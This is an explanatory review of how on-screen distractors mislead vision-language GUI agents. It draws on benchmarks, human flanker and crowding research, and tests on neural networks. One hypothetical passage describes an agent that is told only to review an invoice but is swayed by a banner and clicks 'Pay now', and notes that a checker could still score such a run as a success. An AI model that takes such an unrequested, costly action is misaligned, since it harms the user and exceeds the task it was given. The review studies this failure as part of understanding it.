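# Distractor interference in vision-language agents that operate graphical interfaces

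## Screen-operating agents and the question of distractors

A GUI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer or phone by clicking, typing and scrolling in the graphical user interface, as a person would. Most run on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, including click coordinates. At each step the agent needs one button or field, and the screen nearly always contains dozens of others. Distractor interference occurs when one of those other elements causes the agent to choose the wrong one.

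### One step of a task

Suppose a user asks an agent to check a supplier's invoice before anyone pays it. Below the invoice on the screen are two adjacent buttons, "Review details" and "Pay now". *CONCLICK* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to show why the type of misclick matters. Clicking "Pay now" can start an unwanted payment, while clicking the empty background may do nothing.

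The agent works in a loop. The model receives the goal and a screenshot, usually with a record of its earlier actions. It outputs an action, such as a left click, and a point on the screen. Ordinary software outside the model moves the pointer there and clicks, the interface changes, and the model receives a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches the step limit.

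*WinDeskGround* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2026) divides this work into planning and grounding. Planning means deciding what to do next, such as opening the invoice details, given the goal and the current screen. Grounding turns an instruction such as "click Review details" into a location on the screenshot. The element the instruction refers to is the target. Any other element that could lead the agent to click it instead is a distractor, and a distractor right next to the target, like "Pay now" here, is a flanker.

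*MMBENCH-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes modular agents, in which a general VLM plans and a specially trained model finds the interface element. A native agent does both in one network, which its developers train end to end.

Current grounding models mostly write their coordinates as plain text, one piece (token) after another. Zhao and colleagues put this formally. Let $s$ be the screenshot, $q$ the instruction and $c = (c_1, \dots, c_L)$ a string of tokens that spells out a pair of coordinates. The model gives each token a probability that depends on the screenshot, the instruction and the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole string is the product:

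$$P(c \mid s, q) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} P(c_k \mid s, q, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

The model's answer is the string with the highest probability.

The model writes a pair of coordinates rather than picking from a list of elements, and the click goes to whatever is at that point. Many models use a scale from 0 to 1000 regardless of the size of the screen. Suppose the screen is 1920 pixels wide, with "Review details" between pixels 1200 and 1360 and "Pay now" between pixels 1376 and 1536. A horizontal coordinate of 667 lands at pixel 1281, in the middle of "Review details". A coordinate of 758 lands at pixel 1455, inside "Pay now", so the click pays the invoice.

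To score such answers, benchmark builders record a target box, the rectangle that the target occupies. Click accuracy is the share of predicted clicks that fall inside the target's box:

$$\text{click accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[p_i \in B_i],$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted click on test item $i$, $B_i$ is the target box of that item and the term in the sum equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Zhao and colleagues call the same quantity the hit rate.

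### Pixels and page structure

An agent doesn't have to work from pixels alone. A web page has underlying HTML, and operating systems offer an accessibility tree, a text listing of the elements on the screen with their names and roles, mainly for screen readers. An agent that receives such a listing can specify an element instead of a point on the screen. For the invoice, it would get one line for a button called "Review details" and another for a button called "Pay now", and it would answer with a line number. The buttons have separate lines however close together they are on the screen, though the model can still choose the wrong one.

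Structured input also has problems. Wang and colleagues point out that HTML and accessibility trees vary across platforms, contain a lot of noise and can make the model's input too long. Zhao and colleagues add that older software may expose no usable tree. They also describe a compromise called Set-of-Mark. It overlays markers on the elements of the screenshot so that the model can refer to an element by its marker, but something else has to find the elements first.

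The leading agents now work from pixels. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results on a well-known test of whole desktop tasks, and in its August 2026 version no entry above 50% used the accessibility tree. The best entry that did, a 9-billion-parameter model from August 2025, reached 47.3%. These results are not a fair test of accessibility trees, since the strongest models ran without them. But they do mean that the agents people now build mostly face the harder form of the problem, where the agent also has to tell two buttons apart.

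### Three ways to end up on "Pay now"

An agent that clicks "Pay now" when it should have clicked "Review details" may have gone wrong in quite different places.

Perhaps the agent could not tell the two buttons apart. A VLM divides the screenshot into small squares and represents each as a vector, called a visual token. Small lettering on adjacent buttons can fall into the same square or neighbouring ones, and the resulting vectors may not preserve which label belongs to which place. This would be a failure of perception, in the part of the model that encodes the image. People have a similar weakness, called crowding, in which nearby objects prevent them from recognising the one they are looking for. If perception is the problem, moving the buttons apart or enlarging the screenshot should help, and the wording on the neighbouring button should matter little.

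A model may also represent both buttons accurately and still select the wrong one. It can read out both labels correctly but, when asked for the location of "Review details", return the location of "Pay now". The failure is in selection, the part of grounding that matches the instruction to one of the candidates on the screen. The nearest human parallel is the flanker effect, in which people respond more slowly or less accurately to a target when its neighbours are associated with a different response. If selection is the problem, the error rate should depend on which button is nearby. Most visitors to an invoice page eventually press "Pay now", so it may attract more stray clicks than a "Print" button in the same spot. Enlarging the screenshot should help less than it would if the model represented the buttons poorly.

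Distractors can also cause planning failures, in which screen content diverts an agent from its goal even though its grounding is accurate. For example, an agent might see a red banner reading "Payment due today" above the buttons, infer that paying the bill would be helpful, and click precisely on "Pay now". The distractor need not be near the target and could be a pop-up in the far corner of the screen. Grounding tests cannot detect this failure because they supply the instruction, so the model has no chance to replace it with another.

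In practice, errors in planning, perception and selection are harder to tell apart. With a modular agent, an engineer can read the instruction that the planner passed to the grounding model. If the instruction was "click Review details" but the agent clicked "Pay now", the planner was not at fault. A native agent may write a short passage of reasoning before it acts, which offers similar evidence, but that reasoning may not have produced the click. Perception and selection are harder to separate because both happen inside one network, and a blurred image also provides less information for selecting the right element. Separating them requires an experiment that varies the elements' spacing and labels independently.

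### How capable current agents are

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) tests grounding alone. It has about 1,600 items by Hugging Face's count, with high-resolution screenshots from 23 professional applications, such as Photoshop and PyCharm, where the targets are small. The best model hit 18.9% of the targets when the benchmark appeared. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists scores without tools of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a newer model in November, so the best score has probably risen a little since then.

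Small open models are well behind. The best 8-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained reaches 66.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, or 72.4% if it re-examines enlarged parts of the screenshot before answering. The ten models whose errors they analyze all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the findings about wrong clicks may not hold for a model that misses one target in fourteen.

The same 8-billion-parameter model scores 70.2% on OSWorld-G, a grounding test that includes some instructions the model should refuse, and 86.3% on the grounding level of MMBench-GUI. Wang and colleagues built MMBench-GUI with four levels and over 8,000 tasks on Windows, macOS, Linux, iOS, Android and the web. In the first level, the model answers multiple-choice questions about a screenshot without having to locate anything. The second level tests grounding, the third covers tasks in one application, and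 the fourth covers tasks that run across several. The product pages for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 report neither OSWorld-G nor MMBench-GUI, and the best scores achievable on them today are presumably higher than the small model's. In 2025 Wang and colleagues concluded that general-purpose models plan well but lag badly at precise localisation. The ScreenSpot-Pro score of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, suggests that much of that gap has closed.

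OSWorld tests agents on whole tasks in a running operating system and scores whether they complete them. According to the benchmark summary in gentic.news' *GPT-5.5*, the current version, OSWorld-Verified, has 369 tasks on a live Ubuntu desktop, and the July 2025 rebuild fixed more than 300 bugs in the tasks. On Yutori's list, Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 86.0%, among models with neither an accessibility tree nor the option of running code. The best July 2025 entry in that category scored 43.9%. One agent reaches 90.2%, but it can write code as well as click, and neighbouring buttons cannot mislead it on the steps it performs in code.

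A successor, OSWorld 2.0, is much harder. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of roughly 1.6 hours each, with many weighted checkpoints per task. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 reports that the model scored 89.3% on the offline portion of a later version, 2.1, compared with 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These are partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint passed, so they can be much higher than the share of tasks completed in full. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% by partial score and 41.7% when only fully completed tasks count, in a run for which Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading.

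Click accuracy cannot be converted directly into a task success rate, or the reverse. Claude Fable 5 hits 87.3% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro. If every miss were fatal, a task with twenty clicks of that difficulty would succeed about 7% of the time ($0.873^{20} \approx 0.07$), but the model completes 86.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. This is probably both because everyday desktop buttons are far easier to hit than tiny icons in professional software and because agents notice and repair most of their misses. However, an agent may be unable to repair a miss that triggers a payment.

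### What one accuracy figure leaves out

Click accuracy counts a click on "Pay now" and a click on blank background as the same error. This is Zhang and colleagues' main criticism of the metric, and they found that most misses by their ten models landed on another element.

Measuring interference requires comparing an agent's performance with and without the neighbouring elements, so even a full map of its misses would not be enough. For example, models A and B might both score 80%. If the neighbours were deleted from every screenshot, A might still score 80%, because its misses come from tiny targets and obscure instructions, while B might rise to 95%. The neighbours would then have lowered B's score by fifteen points and A's by none, a difference the original scores don't show. Neighbours can also help. A heading that reads "Invoice details" might guide the click to the right button. If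 neighbours raise accuracy by ten points on half of the screens and lower it by ten on the other half, the average stays the same.

Existing benchmarks mostly do not provide the comparison. ScreenSpot-Pro contains some screens with several windows, but Zhao and colleagues object that it takes them as they occur in natural use, without controlling element density, window overlap or how similar the elements are in meaning. A Photoshop toolbar combines small icons, hardly any text and many neighbouring elements, and any of these could cause a low score. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* reports micro-averages, in which every target counts equally, so PyCharm with 78 targets weighs nearly twice as much as VMware Fusion with 41. A model could do very badly on the crowded panels of one program without much effect on its total.

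Hits can also conceal interference. In the example, "Review details" is 160 pixels wide, so "Pay now" could shift the click almost 80 pixels to the right of centre, nearly to the button's edge, and click accuracy would still count it as correct.

Success rates on whole tasks are even coarser. Wang and colleagues note that OSWorld emphasises the end result without directly assessing the underlying abilities, which makes it hard to say why an agent failed. Mistakes made during a successful run can be just as hard to identify. An agent that opens the wrong menu, notices and goes back gets full marks. An agent that pays the invoice before reviewing the details might also get full marks, if the checker tests only whether the details page is open at the end.

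## Flanker and crowding effects in human vision

Crowding prevents people from recognising an object, while the flanker effect slows their response to an object they can recognise. Papadaki, Chakravarthi and Andersen (2026) point out in *Distinct Spatial Patterns of Flanker Interference* that psychologists have mostly studied the two separately. Crowding experiments usually place objects away from the centre of gaze and let participants take their time. Flanker experiments place them at or near the centre and require fast responses.

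### The flanker task

Barbara and Charles Eriksen introduced the flanker task in 1974. As described in *The arrow of time* (Ridderinkhof, Wylie and colleagues, 2020), participants moved a small lever left or right depending on a target letter that always appeared in the same place. H and K might call for a movement to the left, and S and C for one to the right. Participants had to ignore three other letters on each side of the target, called flankers. Flankers are compatible with the target when they call for the same movement, as in KKKHKKK, and incompatible when they call for the opposite one, as in SSSHSSS.

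Incompatible flankers made participants slower and less accurate. The delay depended on the gap between the letters, measured in degrees of visual angle. One degree covers about one centimetre on a screen 57 cm away. *Reducing the Effects of Adjacent Distractors by Narrowing Attention* (LaBerge, Brown and colleagues, 1991) gives the figures from 1974. With a gap of 0.06°, about half a millimetre at that distance, responses to incompatible displays took roughly 80 milliseconds longer than responses to compatible ones. With gaps of 0.5° and 1.0°, the difference was still about 20 milliseconds, even though participants knew exactly where the target would appear.

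Participants took almost the same time to respond to the central H in KKKHKKK as in HHHHHHH, which suggests that the mere presence of different letters did not cause most of the delay. The Eriksens attributed most of it to response competition. They proposed that participants processed the flankers far enough to begin preparing the other lever movement, and had to suppress it before making the correct one.

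Many later experiments dropped this comparison by using only two letters, one for each response. Servant and Logan (2019), in *Dynamics of attentional focusing in the Eriksen flanker task*, warn that this design allows a shortcut. Every compatible display is uniform (HHHHH) and every incompatible one is mixed (HHSHH), so participants can first check whether all the letters match and focus on the middle letter only if they do not. A slower response to HHSHH might then reflect this extra step rather than a conflict between responses.

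Muscle recordings support the Eriksens' explanation. In a 1985 experiment that Ridderinkhof and colleagues describe, Coles and others measured electrical activity in the muscles for both responses. The muscles for the wrong response became partly active more often on incompatible trials, and the further this activation went, the later the correct response came. In 1979, Charles Eriksen and Schultz had found that flankers interfered most when they appeared with the target or 100 milliseconds before it, and progressively less as the target's head start grew. Making the target fainter or smaller than its flankers increased the delay, presumably because the wrong response then had longer to build up. Eriksen and Schultz concluded that information flows continuously from perception into response preparation, before a person has finished identifying anything.

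### Attention, load and the previous trial

How far away a flanker can interfere depends partly on what the person is attending to. In 1986, Eriksen and St James compared attention to a zoom lens, which can take in a wide area at low power or a small area at high power. Participants searched a circle of eight letters for one of two targets after underlines had marked one to four neighbouring positions. On some trials, the experimenters placed the other target, which called for the wrong response, inside or outside the marked area. Reaction times were consistent with an attended area that changes size with the cue, becomes less efficient as it grows, and fades gradually at its edge.

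LaBerge and colleagues tested the idea without moving the letters. Twenty-four students first had to spot the digit 7 in the middle of a row of Ts and Zs, then respond to a letter that appeared in the same place with flankers around it. The 7 stayed on the screen for 600, 350 or 83 milliseconds, and shorter displays required participants to focus more narrowly on that spot. With the gap fixed at 0.14°, the flanker effect reached about 20 milliseconds after the 350-millisecond digit and was smallest after the 83-millisecond one. A follow-up with slightly wider gaps may have eliminated the effect. Interference from a flanker can therefore range from substantial to almost none at the same distance.

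Nilli Lavie's load theory, from the mid-1990s, holds that people process whatever they have the capacity to process, as Papadaki and colleagues summarise it. Any capacity left over from an easy display goes to the flankers involuntarily, but a demanding display leaves none. Adding items to a display should therefore weaken the influence of any one distractor, provided the distractor is far enough from the target. The evidence is mixed. Papadaki and colleagues cite experiments by Miller in 1991 that varied spacing, attentional focus, perceptual load and other factors, and only spacing changed the flanker effect. The result for attentional focus conflicts with what LaBerge and colleagues found in the same year.

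The flanker effect also depends on the previous trial. In 1992 Gratton, Coles and Donchin reported that it is smaller just after an incompatible trial than just after a compatible one, a pattern called conflict adaptation. People may narrow their attention after a conflict, but memory could produce the same pattern. The experiments in *Conflict Adaptation and Cue Competition during Learning in an Eriksen Flanker Task* (2016), which followed the 1992 procedure, used only four displays (HHHHH, SSHSS, SSSSS and HHSHH). If these appear at random and equally often, a quarter of trials repeat the previous display, and participants may simply repeat their last response. *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0* (2014) reduces this problem by using six letters, each assigned to a different finger. A model that receives each screenshot without any history has no previous trial to adapt to, but an agent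 whose input includes its earlier actions does.

### Crowding and Bouma's rule

The fovea, the central part of the retina, is about 1.7° across and covers less than 1% of the visual field, according to Fridman, Reimer and colleagues (2017), in *SideEye*. Crowding mostly affects vision outside the fovea. A person looking at a cross in the middle of a page can identify a single A some way to the side, but not the A in BOARD at the same distance. The two As are the same size and equally far from the cross, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the difference. According to Rodriguez and Granger (2020), in *On the contrast dependence of crowding*, people remain fully able to detect that something is there but can't identify it.

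The Dutch researcher Herman Bouma measured how close the neighbours have to be. Strasburger (2020), in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, reconstructs the display from Bouma (1970), in *Interaction Effects in Parafoveal Letter Recognition*: a letter such as "a" with an "x" on each side, at varying distances from the point where the participant was looking. Bouma's rule of thumb is that flankers interfere when they are closer to the target than about half the target's distance from the point of gaze. If $\varphi$ is that distance (the target's eccentricity) and $d$ is the critical spacing, both in degrees, then

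$$d \approx b\,\varphi, \qquad b \approx 0.5.$$

Researchers now usually measure $d$ from the centre of the target to the centre of the flanker, whereas Bouma measured the empty space between them. The difference matters only near the fovea, where the centre-to-centre version would need a small added constant to rule out spacings so small that the letters would overlap.

The factor of one half is somewhat high. Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023), in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, measured 13 critical spacings in each of 50 people. A straight line with a small constant explained 82% of the variance in the logarithms of those spacings, so the linear form of the rule fits the data very well. To compare slopes between laboratories, they corrected for differences in method, such as how many letters participants could choose from. The corrected slope was 0.35 for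 Bouma's data, 0.24 for their own and 0.30 on average across five modern studies.

Suppose the invoice page fills a laptop screen 31 cm wide and a person views it from 57 cm. The centres of "Review details" and "Pay now" are then about 2.8 cm, or 2.8°, apart. If the person looks at a field 8 cm to the left of "Review details", that button's eccentricity is 8°. With each label treated as a single object, a factor of 0.5 gives a critical spacing of 4°. "Pay now" is closer than that, so "Review details" should be hard to recognise. A factor of 0.3 gives a critical spacing of 2.4°, so the label should be just legible. If the person instead looks at a point 2 cm from the button, the critical spacing is 1° or less, and crowding from "Pay now" is no longer a problem with either factor.

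People often make such eye movements, even when an experimenter asks them not to. Kurzawski and colleagues obtained an average slope of 0.12 without gaze monitoring and 0.20 with an eye tracker. They attribute the difference to participants who glanced toward where they expected the target.

Crowding depends far more on spacing than on size. Enlarging the letters while keeping their centres in the same places leaves crowding about the same. Crowding gets worse the more the flankers resemble the target. Flankers on the line from the point of gaze through the target interfere over roughly twice the distance of flankers at right angles to that line. Of two flankers on the line, the one farther from the point of gaze usually interferes more, although it is harder to see.

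Much of this geometry follows from how the brain maps the visual field. A degree near the fovea occupies many more millimetres of the primary visual cortex (V1) than a degree in the periphery. If the number of millimetres per degree is roughly $k/\varphi$, then a point at eccentricity $\varphi$ lies at position $k \ln \varphi$ on the cortex, give or take a constant. A flanker at the critical spacing, on the far side of the target, has eccentricity $\varphi + b\varphi$. Its distance from the target on the cortex is

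$$k \ln(\varphi + b\varphi) - k \ln \varphi = k \ln(1 + b),$$

which does not depend on $\varphi$. Pelli and Tillman (2008), in *The uncrowded window of object recognition*, put this fixed distance at 6 mm. Strasburger counts the idea of a constant cortical distance among the statements about crowding that are not quite right, but as an approximation it makes clear why the rule has the form it does. Two objects crowd each other when they are too close together in the brain, and the brain's map is heavily compressed away from the fovea.

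### Pooling and substitution

Researchers disagree about what happens to the crowded object. According to the pooling account, neurons in the visual cortex combine everything within a certain region, and these regions get larger towards the periphery. When the target and its flankers fall into the same region, their features merge. The classic evidence comes from a 2001 study by Parkes and colleagues, whose participants could not report the tilt of a single striped patch among others but could estimate the average tilt of the group. Information about the target had therefore been averaged rather than lost.

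On the substitution account, the brain registers the objects separately but loses track of which one was where, and the person reports a flanker in place of the target. People often make this error, but they also make averaging errors, and the display seems to determine which. In *Crowding changes appearance systematically in peripheral, amblyopic, and developing vision*, participants judged the direction of the gap in a broken ring. When the flankers' gaps differed from the target's by 30°, most errors fell between the two directions, as averaging predicts. When they differed by 90°, most errors matched the flankers.

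Some results are hard to explain by averaging alone. *Visual crowding is a combination of an increase of positional uncertainty, source confusion, and featural averaging* (2017) describes a similar task in which participants reported the target's direction on some crowded trials about as precisely as without interference. In an earlier experiment by the same team, participants had to report both target and flanker. They generally could, but often swapped the two.

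A swapped report does not rule out pooling, however. *Challenges to pooling models of crowding* (2019) distinguishes substitution as an observed error from substitution as a mechanism, and the error can have more than one cause. The model that Fridman and colleagues built on calculates many texture statistics for each region instead of a single average. These statistics preserve a good deal of information about which shapes are present but much less about their arrangement, which fits people's reports of seeing "BORAD" when the word is BOARD. On present evidence, we should probably expect a mixture of blends and swaps from any system that pools information over regions.

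### When more flankers help

Michael Herzog and colleagues have found exceptions to two other predictions of simple pooling, that extra flankers can only worsen performance and that flankers outside the pooling region have no effect. They mostly use a vernier, which is a pair of vertical bars, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset, and ask participants whether the lower bar is shifted left or right. *Does surface completion fail to support uncrowding?* (2025) summarises the basic findings. Adding lines on either side of the vernier makes the judgement much harder. Replacing them with longer lines makes it easier again, and adding more long lines brings performance close to that for the vernier alone.

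In a version described in *The Irreducibility of Vision* (2022), a square drawn around the vernier severely impairs performance, but adding a row of squares on both sides nearly restores it, and the improvement grows with the number of squares. Herzog's explanation is that the squares group together into a row, so the vernier stands out as a separate object.

This relief takes time to develop. *Dynamics of vision* (2025) reports an experiment that showed the vernier and its flankers for 20 or 160 milliseconds. Flankers shaped like rectangles or cubes crowded the vernier less than plain lines did, but only at 160 milliseconds. Some researchers conclude that later stages of vision reduce the crowding by sending information back to earlier ones. Rodriguez and Granger offer a simpler explanation for part of the evidence. They calculate the contrast between a small region and its surroundings,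 much as cells in the retina do, and this measure alone predicts the main findings of several crowding experiments, including cases where adding flankers reduces crowding. They set aside one condition that the measure cannot explain, in which the flanking lines began and ended at different heights and raised thresholds roughly four times as much as the other arrangements did.

In a row of buttons, the number of neighbours may therefore be a poor guide to how much they interfere. A blue button could be easy to recognise among ten identical grey ones, because the grey ones group together, but harder to recognise beside two other blue ones.

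### Measuring both effects in one task

Crowding and flanker experiments differ in so many details that comparing their results can mislead, so Papadaki and colleagues measured both effects with the same display. Participants looked at a cross while a clock face with a single hand appeared for a fraction of a second, 4° to the left or right. They pressed one key if the hand pointed upwards and another if it pointed downwards. The hands of the flanking clocks pointed in the same general direction as the target's hand or in the opposite one.

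The first experiment, with 18 people, prevented crowding by making the flankers smaller than the target and placing them 2° away. Accuracy stayed above 90% in every condition, so participants could clearly recognise the target. Flankers that pointed the opposite way from the target still slowed them down. Two flankers slowed them more than one did, as in crowding. But a flanker between the target and the fixation cross interfered more than one on the far side of the target, the reverse of what happens in crowding.

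In the second experiment, 22 people saw clocks of equal size at spacings of 1.3°, 2° and 2.7°. Accuracy fell as the flankers came closer to the target, and it fell most for flankers on the side away from the cross, as expected from crowding. The delay in correct responses again depended more on the flanker nearer the cross. It was greatest at the widest spacing, where that flanker was only 1.3° from the point of gaze. Papadaki and colleagues suggest that this flanker interfered most because participants saw it best. A clearly visible flanker strongly activates the response associated with it, whereas crowding depends on the target and flanker falling into the same region.

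Crowding lowered accuracy almost entirely on trials where the flankers pointed the opposite way from the target. Papadaki and colleagues think this most likely came from the damaged percept rather than from response competition. A person who blends an upward-pointing target with its flankers, or swaps them, gives a wrong answer only when the flankers point down. Crowding alone can therefore produce a difference in accuracy between compatible and incompatible flankers, which could be mistaken for response competition in tests of systems without reaction times.

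Bjork and Murray (1977) chose flanking letters so that resemblance to the target and confusability with the alternative target could vary independently, in a task meant to minimise competition between responses. A test of a GUI agent could vary neighbouring elements in the same way. One neighbour might look like the target but have an unrelated label, while another looks different but offers a plausible alternative action.

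### Predicted signatures

The table sets out what each effect predicts when an experimenter changes one property of the display.

| Property | Crowding | Flanker effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Recognition of the target fails when neighbours come within a critical distance. | Interference is strongest at close range but continues at distances where the target is easy to recognise. |
| Similarity | Neighbours that look more like the target do more harm. | Evidence on similar appearance is mixed. A neighbour that looks different can interfere if it calls for another response. |
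| Response conflict | A neighbour can spoil recognition even if it calls for no response at all. A choice between two answers may hide the damage when target and neighbour call for the same one. | Interference comes mainly from neighbours that call for a different response. |
| Type of error | The person reports a blend of target and neighbour, or the neighbour itself, and cannot reliably identify the target even without time pressure. | The person makes the neighbour's response, although the target is identifiable. Most trials end in a slow correct response. |

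As the last row shows, flanker and crowding effects can both lead the agent to click the neighbouring button, "Pay now", so that click alone doesn't show which effect occurred. The two can be distinguished by testing whether the agent can read the label "Review details" in its place when it doesn't have to choose between the buttons.

Several finer signatures of crowding depend on the eye's uneven resolution. A VLM that divides a screenshot into equal squares samples the corners as finely as the middle. It has no fovea and, unless it zooms in on part of the image, no equivalent of a point of gaze. It therefore need not show Bouma's proportionality between critical spacing and eccentricity, the greater harm from flankers on the far side of the target, the difference between directions, or the reversed pattern that Papadaki and colleagues found in reaction times. The absence of these effects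 would not be evidence that the model is free of crowding.

A system without a fovea could still show blends, swaps and a dependence on spacing and similarity, because pooling over regions of any kind can produce them. In a uniformly sampled image, the critical spacing should be roughly the same everywhere on the screen and depend on how many pixels or visual tokens separate two elements. Response competition can also occur without a fovea, provided that a legible neighbour can activate a competing answer. The tests on neural networks have to measure this competition through errors or the probabilities of the possible answers, since a model's running time is not a direct counterpart of human hesitation.

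Magnification should also affect people and models differently. If a display doubles in size while a person keeps looking at the same point on it, the spacing between the buttons doubles, but so does their distance from the point of gaze. Under Bouma's rule, the target is as crowded as before. For a model whose squares stay the same size in pixels, doubling the size of the screenshot puts twice as many squares between the two labels, so crowding should decrease.

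## Flanker and crowding tests on neural networks

Researchers have tested neural networks for crowding since 2017, starting with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Most tests of VLMs for the flanker effect and related conflicts date from 2025 and 2026.

### Crowding in image classifiers

Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten even digits and then placed other characters beside the digits. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image and keeps only the strongest responses in each neighbourhood, a step called pooling. Pooling may cause crowding in people, so these networks are a natural place to study it. The images were 1,920 pixels wide and the digits 120, but the researchers shrank each image to 60 by 60 pixels for the plain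 networks, which left a digit about four pixels across. The first-layer filters were five pixels wide, so one filter could take in part of a digit and part of the character next to it.

Networks trained only on single digits became less accurate as flankers moved closer to the target and as their number grew. Pooling in the early layers made the problem worse. Accuracy did not depend on the target's position in the image, which is expected of a network that applies the same filters everywhere and has no fovea.

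The effect of similarity between flankers and targets was less like the effect in humans. Odd digits, which resemble the targets more, did slightly more harm as flankers than unfamiliar handwritten characters. But printed letters did much more harm than either, although they looked less like the targets. About 40% of the letters' pixels were white, compared with about 20% for the handwritten characters, so the letters probably activated the filters more strongly. These errors were not substitutions either, because the networks had learned to answer only with even digits and could not have reported a letter or an odd digit.

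Volokitin and colleagues also trained networks on digits with an odd digit 120 pixels away on each side. These networks recognised flanked digits better than isolated ones, but when the gap doubled to 240 pixels, their accuracy fell below their accuracy on isolated digits. The abstract's claim that training with flankers does not help is therefore true only of arrangements the network has not seen. The researchers concluded that a robust network would need to train on every possible arrangement, which is infeasible. A modern VLM sees far more varied layouts in training, so this objection probably applies to it less strongly.

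Another of their networks imitated the retina. It received eleven concentric crops of the image, each about 1.4 times as wide as the last and all resized to 60 by 60 pixels. After training on single digits, it could recognise a digit among flankers or pasted into a photograph, as long as the digit was near the centre.

Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019), in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, objected that this network sampled the centre repeatedly and may have preferred whatever was there. They tested three larger networks with a display closer to the human experiments. The networks learned eight letters, shown one at a time and always 56 pixels to the left of the centre of a 224-pixel image. The images became coarser towards the edges, to imitate peripheral vision. The researchers then added one or two flanking letters, 25 to 45 pixels from the target.

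Bouma's rule, with a factor of one half, would make flankers harmless when they are more than 28 pixels from the target. The networks showed no such boundary. Their performance improved only mildly with distance, and in some arrangements it was worse at wide spacings than at narrow ones. Pairs of flankers did the most harm along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, whereas in people the worst direction for this display would be horizontal, along the line from the point of gaze to the target. Giving the flankers the opposite brightness from the target, which relieves crowding in people, had no consistent effect. The networks also did not confuse the target with a flanker in the way people do.

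Most of the odd results came from S and H, two letters that appeared only as flankers and were absent from the networks' training data. More broadly, a network trained only on single letters has not been trained to ignore flankers, so unfamiliar input may cause part of the deficit in these crowding tests. The first study supports this reading, since training with flankers removed the deficit at the spacing used in training.

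### Crowding in vision-language models

There seems to be no published test in which a VLM has to identify a target as a flanker is moved towards it step by step. The nearest equivalent is in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026), which tested deepseek-ocr, a model that transcribes images of text, on passages from novels. It varied the font size, line and letter spacing, and image resolution. Across these layouts, the turning points in the error curves matched those predicted from text density and the average amount of information each visual token had to carry.

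This fits the expectation that crowding in a uniformly sampled image should depend on how many visual tokens separate two items. But every letter on such a page is both a target and a flanker, and tighter spacing also puts more text into each token. The results therefore can't show whether a particular neighbour interferes with a particular letter.

Models do much worse when characters overlap. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) printed the two halves of 100 eight-letter English words in red and green and laid one half over the other, so that "hardware" became "hard" on top of "ware". They also cut up the characters of 100 Chinese idioms and joined pieces of different characters together. All ten human participants could read everything. The best model on the English words, GPT-5, identified 20% of them, and no model identified more than about 5% of the idioms. More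 detailed instructions helped a little.

Overlapping strokes differ from neighbouring objects with a gap between them, and few interfaces print one label over another. The results still show that a model can fail to separate two pieces of text that people easily separate by colour. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Neighbours that call for a different answer

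Many of the conflict tests use the Stroop task, from 1935, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as RED printed in blue. The written word slows them down and causes errors. In both Stroop and flanker tests of VLMs, researchers call compatible items congruent and incompatible ones incongruent. The congruency effect is the difference in performance between the two.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, gave conflict tasks to 47 VLMs. In the flanker items, the model had to identify the symbol in the middle of a group. Other items put a misleading label on a picture, such as "skateboard" on a tennis racket, or showed a giraffe in the ocean and asked where giraffes live. Harder "squared" versions added a second, independent conflict. The listed tasks total 7,142, including the classic Stroop and flanker items. The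 team gives the benchmark's size as 4,410, which counts only the realistic pictures.

On the ordinary versions, mean accuracy was 0.852 for congruent items and 0.567 for incongruent ones, a congruency effect of 0.285. On the squared versions it was 0.634 and 0.297. Wang, Li and colleagues write that flanker-style items and conflicts over visual properties, such as whether a face looks happy, produced the largest effects among the ordinary tasks, with gaps of about 0.43 to 0.45. Their breakdown by task gives a very different picture of the flanker items:

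| Task | Congruent | Incongruent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker, letters | 0.873 | 0.860 | 0.013 |
| Flanker, numbers | 0.859 | 0.824 | 0.035 |
| Word laid over a picture of an object | 0.977 | 0.813 | 0.164 |
| Label that contradicts a visual property | 0.971 | 0.562 | 0.409 |
| Squared flanker, letters | 0.564 | 0.329 | 0.235 |
| Squared flanker, numbers | 0.578 | 0.344 | 0.234 |

The gap for ordinary letter flankers is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The breakdown also does not fit the overall averages. The lowest congruent score among the ordinary tasks is 0.859, so those scores cannot average 0.852. Perhaps the two sets of figures cover different models or items. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the claim that flankers are among the most harmful conflicts for VLMs is unreliable. The breakdown suggests that most VLMs can handle an ordinary row of letters or numbers,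 and that the large losses come from misleading labels and the squared tasks.

Language models that receive the flanker task as text show larger effects. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports a test with 32 strings of five to eleven letters, such as XXCXX (congruent) and BBCBB (incongruent). The models were almost perfect on congruent strings but scored about 40% to 60% on incongruent ones, while people score 93% to 96%. Even when the models got incongruent strings right, they gave the correct answer a lower probability than on congruent strings. This lower probability is probably the closest counterpart to a slow correct response in a person.

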